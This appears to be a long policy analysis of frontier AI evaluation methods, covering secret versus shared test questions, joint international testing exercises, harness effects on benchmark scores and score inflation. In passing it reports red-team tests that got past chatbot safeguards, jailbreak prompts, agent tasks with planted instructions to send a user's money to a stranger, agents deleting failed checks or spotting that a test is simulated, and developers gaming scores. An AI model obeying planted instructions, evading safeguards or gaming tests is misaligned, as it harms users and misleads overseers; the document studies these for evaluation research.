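Defenders can reply that such an error misleads fewer people when other testers use different questions. If one team finds a model harmless and another finds it dangerous, the disagreement gives both a reason to check their work. Testers could also publish questions they no longer use, so that outsiders could at least judge the quality of past tests. Both replies depend on testers comparing results, which they may be reluctant to do when the subject is sensitive.

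Secrecy can also extend beyond the test questions. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the US government had completed a framework for testing advanced models without disclosing the document, the metrics or the starting date. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Keeping questions out of training data doesn't require this much secrecy. The security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private but publishes each model's results and the method behind them, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Readers still have to trust that the hidden items are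 good.

Small separate tests may also produce weak evidence. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They tested two on a scenario about an explosive device and two on one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or triggered other safeguards. The investigators got around these and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The office withheld its prompts and methods. It agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the four.

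A few trials can't show which model is safest, but one success is enough to show that someone can get past a model's safeguards. Small tests are therefore much better for finding a problem than for ruling one out. Even this evidence of a problem is a little unclear, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. OpenAI asked where some of the details had come from, which readers can't easily determine without the prompts.

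The shortage of testers is a harder objection to answer. The whole field consists of a few dozen organisations, according to one nonprofit's chief executive quoted by NPR, and outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Its tests may still be excellent, but people who share offices and career paths may make the same assumptions about what to look for. Spreading the same few experts over more tests could produce many poor tests with similar gaps.

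More money and time would help. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be. But such a law has to define an adequate evaluation, and the easiest way to do that is to list required tests.

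## The case for sharing methods but not test questions

A law could instead specify how evaluators must test a model and what they must report, but leave the test questions to them. Most government institutes already work roughly like this. They agree on procedure and reporting, then each chooses or writes its own tasks.

The argument for sharing methods is that nobody benefits when ten institutes each run a test badly in their own way, so they may as well learn one good method. Separate questions are still worthwhile, because one institute's questions may reveal a problem that another's missed.

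Governments also find it easier to agree on methods than on test questions. They can agree on how to calculate a margin of error without settling whose interests the tests should serve. Questions about making nerve agents are dangerous to share, and even allies have their own aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the Network's first points of agreement and added that the agency's AI centre would keep advocating for US interests.

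### From the objective to the final score

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed the most detailed agreement so far, a guide called *Best Practice*, in July 2026, after running joint testing exercises. The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, mainly of capabilities. Suppose such an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into computers.

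The evaluator first writes down what the evaluation is for, because measuring the risk of misuse requires a different benchmark from ranking models for a customer. Then it defines the ability it will measure. "Finding known kinds of flaw in source code" is a better definition than "hacking ability", which is too vague, but it needs a note that it leaves out exploiting the flaws. If the ability has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately, so that it doesn't mistake remembering past attacks for skill at reading code.

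Next, the evaluator surveys existing benchmarks. It records what each one is supposed to measure, reads some of the questions if it can, and decides whether they test the ability itself or only something related. It looks for varied questions of suitable difficulty and considers whether models may have seen them in training. It also looks for human scores on the same questions, because without them it is hard to tell whether 10% is a strong or weak result.

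The evaluator then designs its protocol, which covers the prompts, settings, number of attempts and grading. The protocol should resemble real use as far as the budget allows.

For elicitation, the Network advises evaluators to divide their questions into three sets that don't overlap. An evaluator with 200 questions might use 4 to see how the model behaves, 150 to try different prompts and settings, and the last 46 only for the final score. If it tuned its prompts on the questions used for the final score, the prompts would fit the quirks of those questions and the score would be too high. The Network counts this among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

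Dividing the questions makes the final score less precise. With 46 questions, a final score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%, which is too wide to distinguish most leading models. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can reserve a much larger share for the final test.

The evaluator first runs the test in small batches to catch bugs before paying for a full run. It logs all the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model's version, the company that served it and all the settings. It keeps debugging throughout by reading transcripts to check whether the model misunderstood its instructions, refused to answer or cheated, for example by looking up answers online or deleting a check that it had failed. The company serving the model may also have compressed it to save money, which can make it less capable.

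To catch that last problem, the Network advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. This is sensible for a coding benchmark, but it could give false reassurance about a dangerous ability, because the developer may have got a low score by making little effort. An evaluator that makes the same mistake will match the developer's score and have no reason to look further.

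### Grading and prompting

The Network distinguishes between grading a model's answers and generating them. Grading should always use the same criteria and the same graders for every model, because otherwise a difference in two models' scores may come from a difference between graders. The prompts and settings used to generate the answers can be the same or different, depending on what the evaluator wants to learn.

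Suppose one model refuses a third of the hacking questions when given the standard prompt, and another refuses none. To learn how the models respond to ordinary users, an evaluator should give both the same prompt and report the difference. To learn what the first model could do for a criminal who gets past its refusals, the evaluator should keep changing the prompt until the model makes a real attempt, then grade that attempt exactly as it graded the other model's.

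This addresses much of the worry that a single harness understates what some models can do, but it makes the results depend heavily on the evaluator's effort. Two evaluators can both say they drew out a model's best performance even if one spent a day on it and the other a month. The Network asks evaluators to record each change they tried and how it affected the results, so readers can at least see how much work they did.

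Grading every model the same way can also repeat the same mistake across all of them, such as marking a successful attack as a failure. So the Network wants evaluators to check LLM judges against human graders on a representative sample, and it suggests using several judges or marking schemes.

Like Kapoor and colleagues, the Network warns that automation favours abilities that a machine can score easily. In chemistry, for example, a computer can mark a multiple-choice question about reaction temperatures, but a chemist has to judge whether a model's advice would rescue a failing experiment. Evaluators who automate everything may learn a lot about models' knowledge of chemistry but little about their usefulness in a laboratory.

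The Network recommends deciding explicitly whether automation suits the purpose and combining it with human review. Automated tests could, for example, serve as a first screen. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute similarly advises evaluators with little money to start with light tests and go deeper if they find signs of a problem. But if every institute screens this way, a hazard that light tests can't detect may never get a deeper test.

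### The American drafts and the European rules

The Network based its guide on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices that the US agency announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST released the initial draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Its list of AI news in early December included no final version. The draft covers many of the same topics as the Network's guide, but it also applies to AI agents and covers how to analyse and report results.

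NIST says the Network's early consensus reflected many of the efforts of NIST's own centre, and the Network often refers readers to the American draft for details. The agreement of ten governments is therefore weaker evidence for the method than ten separate conclusions would be, and an omission in the draft could spread widely.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) identifies what looks like a blind spot. It argues that evaluators should measure reliability as a separate objective, because an average score hides how a model fails. One agent with a score of 70% may fail the same 30% of tasks every time, so its users can learn to avoid them, while another with the same score may fail different tasks on each run. Failures also range from an answer in the wrong format to a deleted database, but an accuracy score counts them equally.

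The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and the models are now old. But their point about averages doesn't depend on the trend. If everyone follows a method that reports average accuracy, everyone may overlook a model that nearly always behaves well but occasionally behaves very badly.

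The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires developers' model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects the model's ability and not a flaw in the test, such as a broken grader. It is externally valid if it holds in real conditions, and reproducible if someone else can repeat the test and get the same result. The Network's advice to testers serves the same ends. Debugging helps with internal validity, realistic protocols with external validity, and full logs with reproducibility.

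A developer can meet all three requirements with its own questions, so the Code fits the middle position. But the requirements concern the quality of each evaluation, so a developer could meet them in every test it runs and still have no test for some hazard, unless another rule required one.

Neither the Network's guide nor NIST AI 800-2 offers much help to an evaluator that wants to write new questions. The Network's guide leaves that subject out, and one of its criteria for choosing a benchmark is whether others have already reported results on it. Evaluators who follow the guide could easily end up using the same public questions, while the middle position requires that they not share questions.

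NIST has since drafted a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design an assessment around its own goals, presented in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation puts its AI system through a set of "events", which produce data on whatever it wants to measure. Two organisations could follow the same four stages without sharing any questions. However, the framework is for assessing AI systems of every kind, not specifically for finding dangerous abilities in frontier models.

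### What evaluators can publish without the questions

If the questions stay secret, readers need some other way to judge a result. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests that evaluators state the test's purpose, method, settings and limitations, and any conflict of interest. If they can't release the questions, it suggests they explain how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps provide made-up examples. It says they can give more detail to governments and other trusted bodies, and tell the developer exactly which weaknesses they found.

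Evaluators can also publish only some of the questions. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends this because it lets outside experts judge a test's quality without spoiling the whole test. The Canadian institute points out that the hidden questions also serve as a control. If a model scores 80% on the published questions and 60% on hidden ones of the same difficulty, the gap suggests contamination. Since developers can also train on imitations of the published questions, the institute thinks evaluators need to hold back a large proportion, but nobody has settled how large.

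Even excellent documentation doesn't make scores on different questions comparable. If a model gets 40% on a British test and 60% on an American one, the American questions may be easier. Evaluators can partly solve this by running the same few well-known models on both tests. If those models also score about 20 points higher on the American test, the two results probably agree. The Network recommends such baselines for interpreting scores, but they work only if the two tests measure roughly the same ability.

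Sampling error makes comparison harder still. In the Canadian institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model's score of 87 would therefore be little evidence that it was better.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme is a working example of the middle position because it uses outside datasets and common scoring. Contributors have a reason to take part because they learn how leading models did on their questions, MeriTalk reports.

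### Shared software and a shared format

Software can do much to keep methods consistent. Inspect, UK AISI's free testing program, sends questions to models, handles errors and logs the results. It comes with many public benchmarks installed, but its parts are interchangeable, so an institute can substitute its own secret questions and keep the rest. Evaluators who use it write less of this code themselves, so they have fewer chances to introduce bugs.

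The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on the software used to run it. Researchers have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* attributes the discrepancy to different harnesses, the programs that run the test. This is a good argument for shared software, since a 15-point difference caused by harnesses gives no information about the model.

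It is also an argument against relying on one program. Researchers at Hugging Face investigated because the scores conflicted. If everyone had used the harness that gave 48.8, the number would have seemed reliable. A bug in Inspect could similarly make a dangerous model look weak to every institute that uses the software. Institutes could guard against this with little effort by occasionally repeating part of a test with other software.

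*Every Eval Ever* standardises how tests are recorded but lets testers choose their own software. Each record identifies the model, who ran the test, whether they also developed the model, how they accessed it, and the settings they used. It also includes the results and instructions for reading them, because a score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on most coding tests. Individual questions and answers go in a separate, optional file, so an institute that keeps its questions secret can still publish everything else. Free tools convert results from Inspect and two other popular programs into this format.

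The project also keeps conflicting results side by side, as it does for LLaMA, and no one can quietly overwrite them. By May 2026 its repository held more than 200,000 results from 2,273 benchmarks, which came in 31 formats.

Those results also show how little testers usually report. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says that model providers named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time, and gave the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, less than 25% of the time. *Every Eval Ever* accepts incomplete records and marks what is missing, so old results are easy to include, but developers can still leave out whatever they like.

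### Common methods can have common gaps

The main objection to the middle position is that a shared method can create shared blind spots even when every question is different. The Network's guide leaves out tests of agents, red-teaming (attempts to get past a model's safeguards), propensity evaluations, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something. It also leaves out both assessments that require expert judgement and the open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues favour. A model that sabotages its user's work, or that can break into a bank's computer systems only when it has tools and many hours, might do nothing alarming on any test the guide covers.

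These omissions matter more if evaluators treat the guide as a complete list. A new organisation with little money will tend to start with the tests that come with clear instructions and free software. Customers and regulators may then accept its work as adequate because it followed international best practice.

The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives institutes no common threshold for release. They can use NIST's work on statistics to estimate how precise a score is, but not to decide what level of hacking ability is too high.

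Defenders can reply that this is the Network's first such guide and that it lists its omissions openly. The guide refers readers to METR's protocol for testing agents and to advice on uplift studies from RAND, a research institute. It also suggests a "layered" approach that combines automated tests with other kinds. AISI says the members will pay particular attention to agents in their next round of guidance, and UK AISI published a plan for technical standards in October 2026. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) began to fill another gap by announcing a draft on uplift studies. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses.) Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

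This is a good reason to expect better guidance, but evaluators have to test models now. The Network says only that many of them "may find it useful" to add other kinds of test, which is weak encouragement for work that costs much more than an automated benchmark. Agents can already cause real incidents, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. For now, the members agree most on the tests that are easiest to run and least on several that are directly relevant to the worst outcomes.

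Still, outsiders can find gaps in a published method more easily than in one that a lab or institute keeps private. Anyone can read the Network's list of exclusions and build a test for something on it. The Princeton researchers could object to NIST's neglect of reliability because NIST had published its draft and asked for comments.

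## Do different testers get the same result without a common procedure?

Before writing their guide to good testing, the members of the International Network jointly tested several models to see where their methods differed. They published results from three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the November exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same arithmetic problems, and their scores differed by more than 6 percentage points. AI companies coordinate much less, and three of them have run the same coding benchmark in at least six ways. On a recent benchmark of puzzle games, a different harness raised one model's score by about 30 points.

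### A bug and a choice of prompt

In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks. One was GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

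The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was the token limit, which caps how much the model can write. If the limit is too low, the model may be cut off before it reaches an answer. The other was output parsing, in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the program extracts the wrong part of the text, it will mark a correct answer as wrong. Once the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

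Singapore's first result, 89.9%, made the model appear to fail more than two and a half times as often as it really did. That figure doesn't look suspicious by itself, so a team working alone could easily have published it.

The teams also used SQuAD2.0 to see how often the model would make something up. The test asks questions about short passages, including questions the passage doesn't answer. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it gave). This time the teams prompted the model differently on purpose.

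| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The four worked examples may explain Singapore's lead over Britain. The American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so it is unclear which change helped more. None of the teams made a mistake. Britain's score is probably the better guide to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to the best the model can do. The institutes suggested reporting the whole range of scores that different prompts produce.

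Only the American team ran the third benchmark, a general-knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may have widened the gap. After discussing this result, the members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### Shared tests, separate graders

Singapore led the next exercise, in which native speakers had a large part. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test in ten languages whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would help with crime, breaches of privacy or copyright violations. Some prompts were jailbreaks, which are meant to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran all the tests, and institutes with speakers of each language graded the responses. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*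 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

One institute ran nearly everything, so these results provide little evidence about whether independent testers would agree. They provide more evidence about grading. An LLM judge also graded the responses, and it disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of those in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave a warning but helped anyway, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. For example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what condition the hair needed to be in. The judge rated this acceptable, but the human graders didn't.

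The same prompt can also call for different answers in different places. Canada's team graded the Cantonese responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would not have been a violation there.

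In every language of its jailbreak test, Singapore put the developer's or operator's instructions in the same message as the user's text. Chatbots normally receive the two separately, and combining them made it less clear which instructions the model should obey. Jailbreak protections were the weakest of all the safeguards, and the combined messages may be part of the reason. Comparing languages couldn't show how much the format contributed to the weakness, because every language used the same one.

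The third exercise moved on to agents. The Network published its results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and the full report followed six months later. Part of the exercise tested two models on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks were of three kinds:

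- The user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport.
- The user asked for something ordinary, but a file or website contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.
- The user asked for something ordinary that an agent could do unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, reported that Model A, the larger one, passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, while Model B passed 14% to 35%. These numbers are hard to interpret because an agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing an ordinary request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the ordinary tasks ended in technical failure. A low pass rate could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous or just that it was bad at using its tools,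 and France's team recommended reporting each kind of task separately.

Several institutes graded the English runs, so their results show how far human graders agree. In their chapters, Canada, Korea and France reported overall English pass rates for Model A between 57% and 60%. The institutes agreed less on some of the smaller groups of tasks. On Model B's 25 ordinary tasks, Japan reported a pass rate of 28% (about seven tasks) and Australia 12% (about three). Seah and colleagues write that graders disagreed about what counted as harm, such as sending someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders also chose "not applicable" more readily than others.

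LLM judges did worse than they had on ordinary conversations, although the models and tasks also differed. One judge disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

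Separate teams also found problems that an English test would have missed. In one task, the agent had to pose as customer service for the phone company Safaricom and get a customer to change a mobile-payment PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. Korea's team compared the same tasks in English and Korean and found that 50 of the 112 runs that passed in English failed in Korean.

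A good result in another language could also mislead. Model B resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's team attributed this to the model being worse at following them in Farsi. The team expects the model to become less safe as its Farsi improves.

### Which settings changed the hacking scores

In the other part of the July exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on hacking. They used two public benchmarks, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder tasks). In each task, an agent had to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time to measure its effect.

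The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than anything else tested. Model E solved about 67% of Intercode but only 10% of Cybench, and Model F solved about 57% and 8%. With two other prompts, Model E scored 62% and 63% on Intercode, but neither changing the prompt nor removing a tool had a statistically significant effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes.

Temperature, the randomness setting, did matter for Model E, whose scores fell when it was high. Model F's scores barely changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited the randomness. The detailed results are clear on this, but the key findings in Seah and colleagues' report and UK AISI's summary both swap the two models, an error that joint work by nine institutions evidently didn't catch.

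These results suggest that two testers could use different prompts and still roughly agree about a model's hacking ability. But if they used different benchmarks, one might call Model E a competent hacker while the other reported that it failed nine times out of ten. This is a reason for testers to share questions when they want to compare models, and to use more than one benchmark.

The institutes found that tools made little difference, but the agents could work around the change they tested. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, Python was still installed, so the agents ran it from the command line. On Intercode, this took Model E 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. A change that an agent couldn't work around might have affected the scores much more.

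The agents also failed some tasks partly because the test was broken. In one Intercode task, both agents failed all ten attempts, probably because the test environment couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Another task told the agent to use "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A better agent might have solved the tasks anyway, but the scores may understate what these models could do.

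The institutes found these faults by reading transcripts. Comparing scores wouldn't have revealed them, because the institutes had agreed to use the same tasks in the same environment.

### How three labs ran SWE-bench Verified

AI labs don't usually share logs with their rivals to find out why their scores differ. The OpenAI researcher who proposed outside testing reviewed the companies' published methods for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI has since retired. The methods differed between companies and between models from the same company.

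| Models | Problems used | Runs averaged | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Not given | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Anthropic: Claude 4 to Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 for Opus 4.5 | No planning tool, reasoning apparently off |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Anthropic: Mythos and Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | Maximum reasoning effort |
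| OpenAI: o3-mini onwards | 477 | 4 for o3-mini | Custom subset |
| Google: Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | 10 | Command line, file tool and submit tool |

Some of these differences matter less than others. Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. Leaving out 23 problems can shift a score by only a few points. If a model solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 problems, its score on all 500 is between 76.3% and 80.9%, depending on how many of the missing problems it would solve. A shift of that size can still change the order of two closely matched models.

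Tools and reasoning could have larger effects, but published scores don't show how large. When Anthropic turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6, any improvement over Opus 4.5 combined the effects of a new model and a new procedure. One table in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 compared several models on SWE-bench Verified, but according to the researcher, only the scores of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were comparable with each other.

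OpenAI changed its procedure for AIME, the mathematics competition, even more. It had its o1 model answer each question 64 times and scored only the most common answer, a method called voting. For o3 it used 8 answers, and by GPT-5 it had apparently dropped voting and given the model tools. Voting removes occasional slips, and tools let a model calculate instead of working everything out in words, so these scores measure somewhat different abilities. OpenAI warned readers not to compare scores with and without tools.

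All of this can happen without bad intentions. The researcher writes that the weeks before a launch are chaotic, and that a company may plan ten runs, lose three to technical problems and report an average of five rather than delay the release.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. Its makers originally ran every model with the same prompt and a plain harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that they wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who build special software for the games. Their concern was reasonable, since Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

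The scoring rewards models for needing few moves. On each level, the number of moves a skilled human needed is divided by the number the model needed, and the result is squared to give the model's score, up to a maximum of 100%. If the human took 10 moves and the model took 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25%. A model that forgets what it has learned and tries things again loses a lot of points.

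OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the plain harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise old messages instead. With those two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

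OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its explanation is convincing, and the benchmark's co-founder François Chollet accepted the settings. He distinguished them from harnesses made specially for the benchmark because they are general features that any customer can use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

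ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now reports results for both kinds of harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The standard run cost about $26,000 and the adapter run about $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning was switched off.

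The gap remained with GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version that OpenAI released in November. It scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Publishing both scores doesn't ensure that people compare the right ones. After the September results, many reports set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits it made this mistake too. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but a good part of the reported gain came from the change of harness.

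The harness mattered much more here than the missing Python tool did in the hacking tests. An agent can find another way to run Python, but it can't recover reasoning that the harness has deleted. Testers may not know whether an agent can work around a change until they run the test both ways.

### Compare first, then agree

The November exercise is a strong argument for comparing results. Singapore's bug was discovered because two other teams had tested the same model and got higher scores. Hugging Face likewise investigated LLaMA 65B because its MMLU scores conflicted. If all three teams in the November exercise had used Singapore's code, they would probably all have reported about 90%. Similarly, if ten institutes had repeated the original ARC-AGI-3 test of GPT-5.6 Sol with the plain harness, they would all have got low scores and had no reason to doubt them.

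For the hacking tests in February 2025, the institutes moved towards agreeing in advance, settling the prompts and using the same software, Inspect, from the start. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this made reviewing faster and saved time that they might otherwise have spent reconciling their results. The drawback is that reconciling results was how they had found the bug in November.

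Differences between testers aren't useful by themselves, though. The labs ran SWE-bench Verified in many ways, but their scores showed very little about which choices mattered, because each lab tested its own models and changed several things at once. The institutes learned more because they tested the same model, shared their logs and kept looking until they found the cause of their differences.

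So testers could get most of both benefits by first setting up a test separately, running it on the same model and investigating any disagreement. After fixing the bugs, they would agree on a standard version for comparing models, but keep running a few variations to see how much the result depends on the setup. The July hacking tests used the second half of this plan, starting from a common baseline and then deliberately changing it. ARC Prize's two harnesses serve a similar purpose.

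Testers could do most of this work in advance on older public models, because faults such as a broken parser or a wrong file name are the same whichever model is being tested. Waiting for each new model would be slow. The November exercise took two months, with weekly meetings, to cover three fairly easy benchmarks, whereas outside evaluators often get two weeks' notice or less before a release.

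### What the joint exercises cannot show

All three exercises used mostly public benchmarks and models that are now old. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, but accepted this because they wanted to study their methods. On a nearly saturated test, one team can't get a much higher score from a model than another. Testers might disagree far more on difficult tasks, where skilful prompting could determine whether a model succeeds.

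The hacking results may not carry over to newer models for a similar reason. Extra tokens didn't help Models E and F, which often repeated themselves or gave up. Seah and colleagues warn that a stronger model might use a larger token budget well, so a limit that made no difference in 2025 could now cause testers to miss an ability. They also tried only two alternative prompts, and the margins of error were wide.

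The fraud and leak tests have further weaknesses. The institutes graded a single run of each model in each language, and a difference of 2 percentage points is only about three of the 156 tasks. The simulated tools also sometimes revealed that the scenario was not real. In English, Model A appeared to detect the simulation at least twice and Model B at least five times. An agent that agrees to commit fraud when it has detected a simulation might refuse in real life.

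The institutes also met, discussed their plans and sometimes shared prompts, so testers with no contact might differ more than these institutes did. None of the exercises involved a dangerous unreleased model controlled by its developer, which would have posed the hardest practical problem. The Network doesn't seem to have published a fourth exercise, and AISI mentioned none when it described the members' work in July 2026.

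The largest gap is that nobody knew the models' true abilities. When the three institutes finally agreed that Llama solved about 95% or 96% of the maths problems, this showed that their procedures matched, but not that they would all notice a dangerous ability. To test that, someone could train a hidden ability into a model, give the model to several institutes without telling them what to look for, and count how many find it.

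## Do scores on a common test rise without the ability or safety behind them?

Testers who agree on a model's score have probably run the test correctly, but the model may still be worse than the score suggests. If the answers were in its training data, for example, every tester will get the same inflated score.

A score can rise without a matching improvement in the model in at least four ways.

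| Route | What happens | Do secret questions prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model sees the questions or answers in training | Mostly, if they stay secret and don't come from public sources |
| Training on similar tasks | The developer trains the model on the kind of task in the test | No, if the developer knows the kind of task |
| Choosing the best of many versions | The developer tests many versions and announces the highest score | Not if the developer learns each version's score |
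| Recognising the test | The model notices that it is being tested and behaves differently | Only if the questions themselves would have given the test away |

An inflated score creates a blind spot when it makes a model look safer than it is, as on a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests. On a hacking test, inflation makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which may waste effort but doesn't hide the danger. Most of the evidence of inflation comes from ordinary tests of ability, where it misleads customers more than it endangers anyone.

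Inflated ability scores can still hide a danger indirectly. If several harmless older models score 70% on a hacking test because they have memorised the answers, a new model that scores 75% through real skill won't stand out.

### How much of a high score is real

A simple model shows how much to discount a high score. Let S = T + E, where S is a model's score, T is its true quality at whatever the test is meant to measure, and E is anything that affects its score on this test only, such as luck or special preparation. Measure each from its average across models, so that a score of 20 means 20 points above average. If T and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected true quality of a model with score s is:

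E[T | S = s] = s · var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

The E before the bracket stands for "expected value", and var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs between models. The best prediction of T from S is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of T and S divided by the variance of S. Since T and E are independent, that covariance is var(T), and the variance of S is var(T) + var(E). The fraction is therefore the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality.

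If the two variances are equal, the fraction is a half, so a model that scores 20 points above average is probably about 10 points better than average. If the test then becomes a condition for release, and some developers prepare for it heavily while others hardly prepare at all, the test-specific variance might triple. The fraction would then fall to a quarter, and a model with the same 20-point lead would probably be only about 5 points better than average.

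Choosing the highest-scoring version of a model makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer trains 27 versions, and T and E each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 14. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version scores about 28 points above average but is only about 14 points better. If the test-specific variance triples, the winner scores about 40 points above average but is only about 10 points better, so the developer announces a higher score for a worse model.

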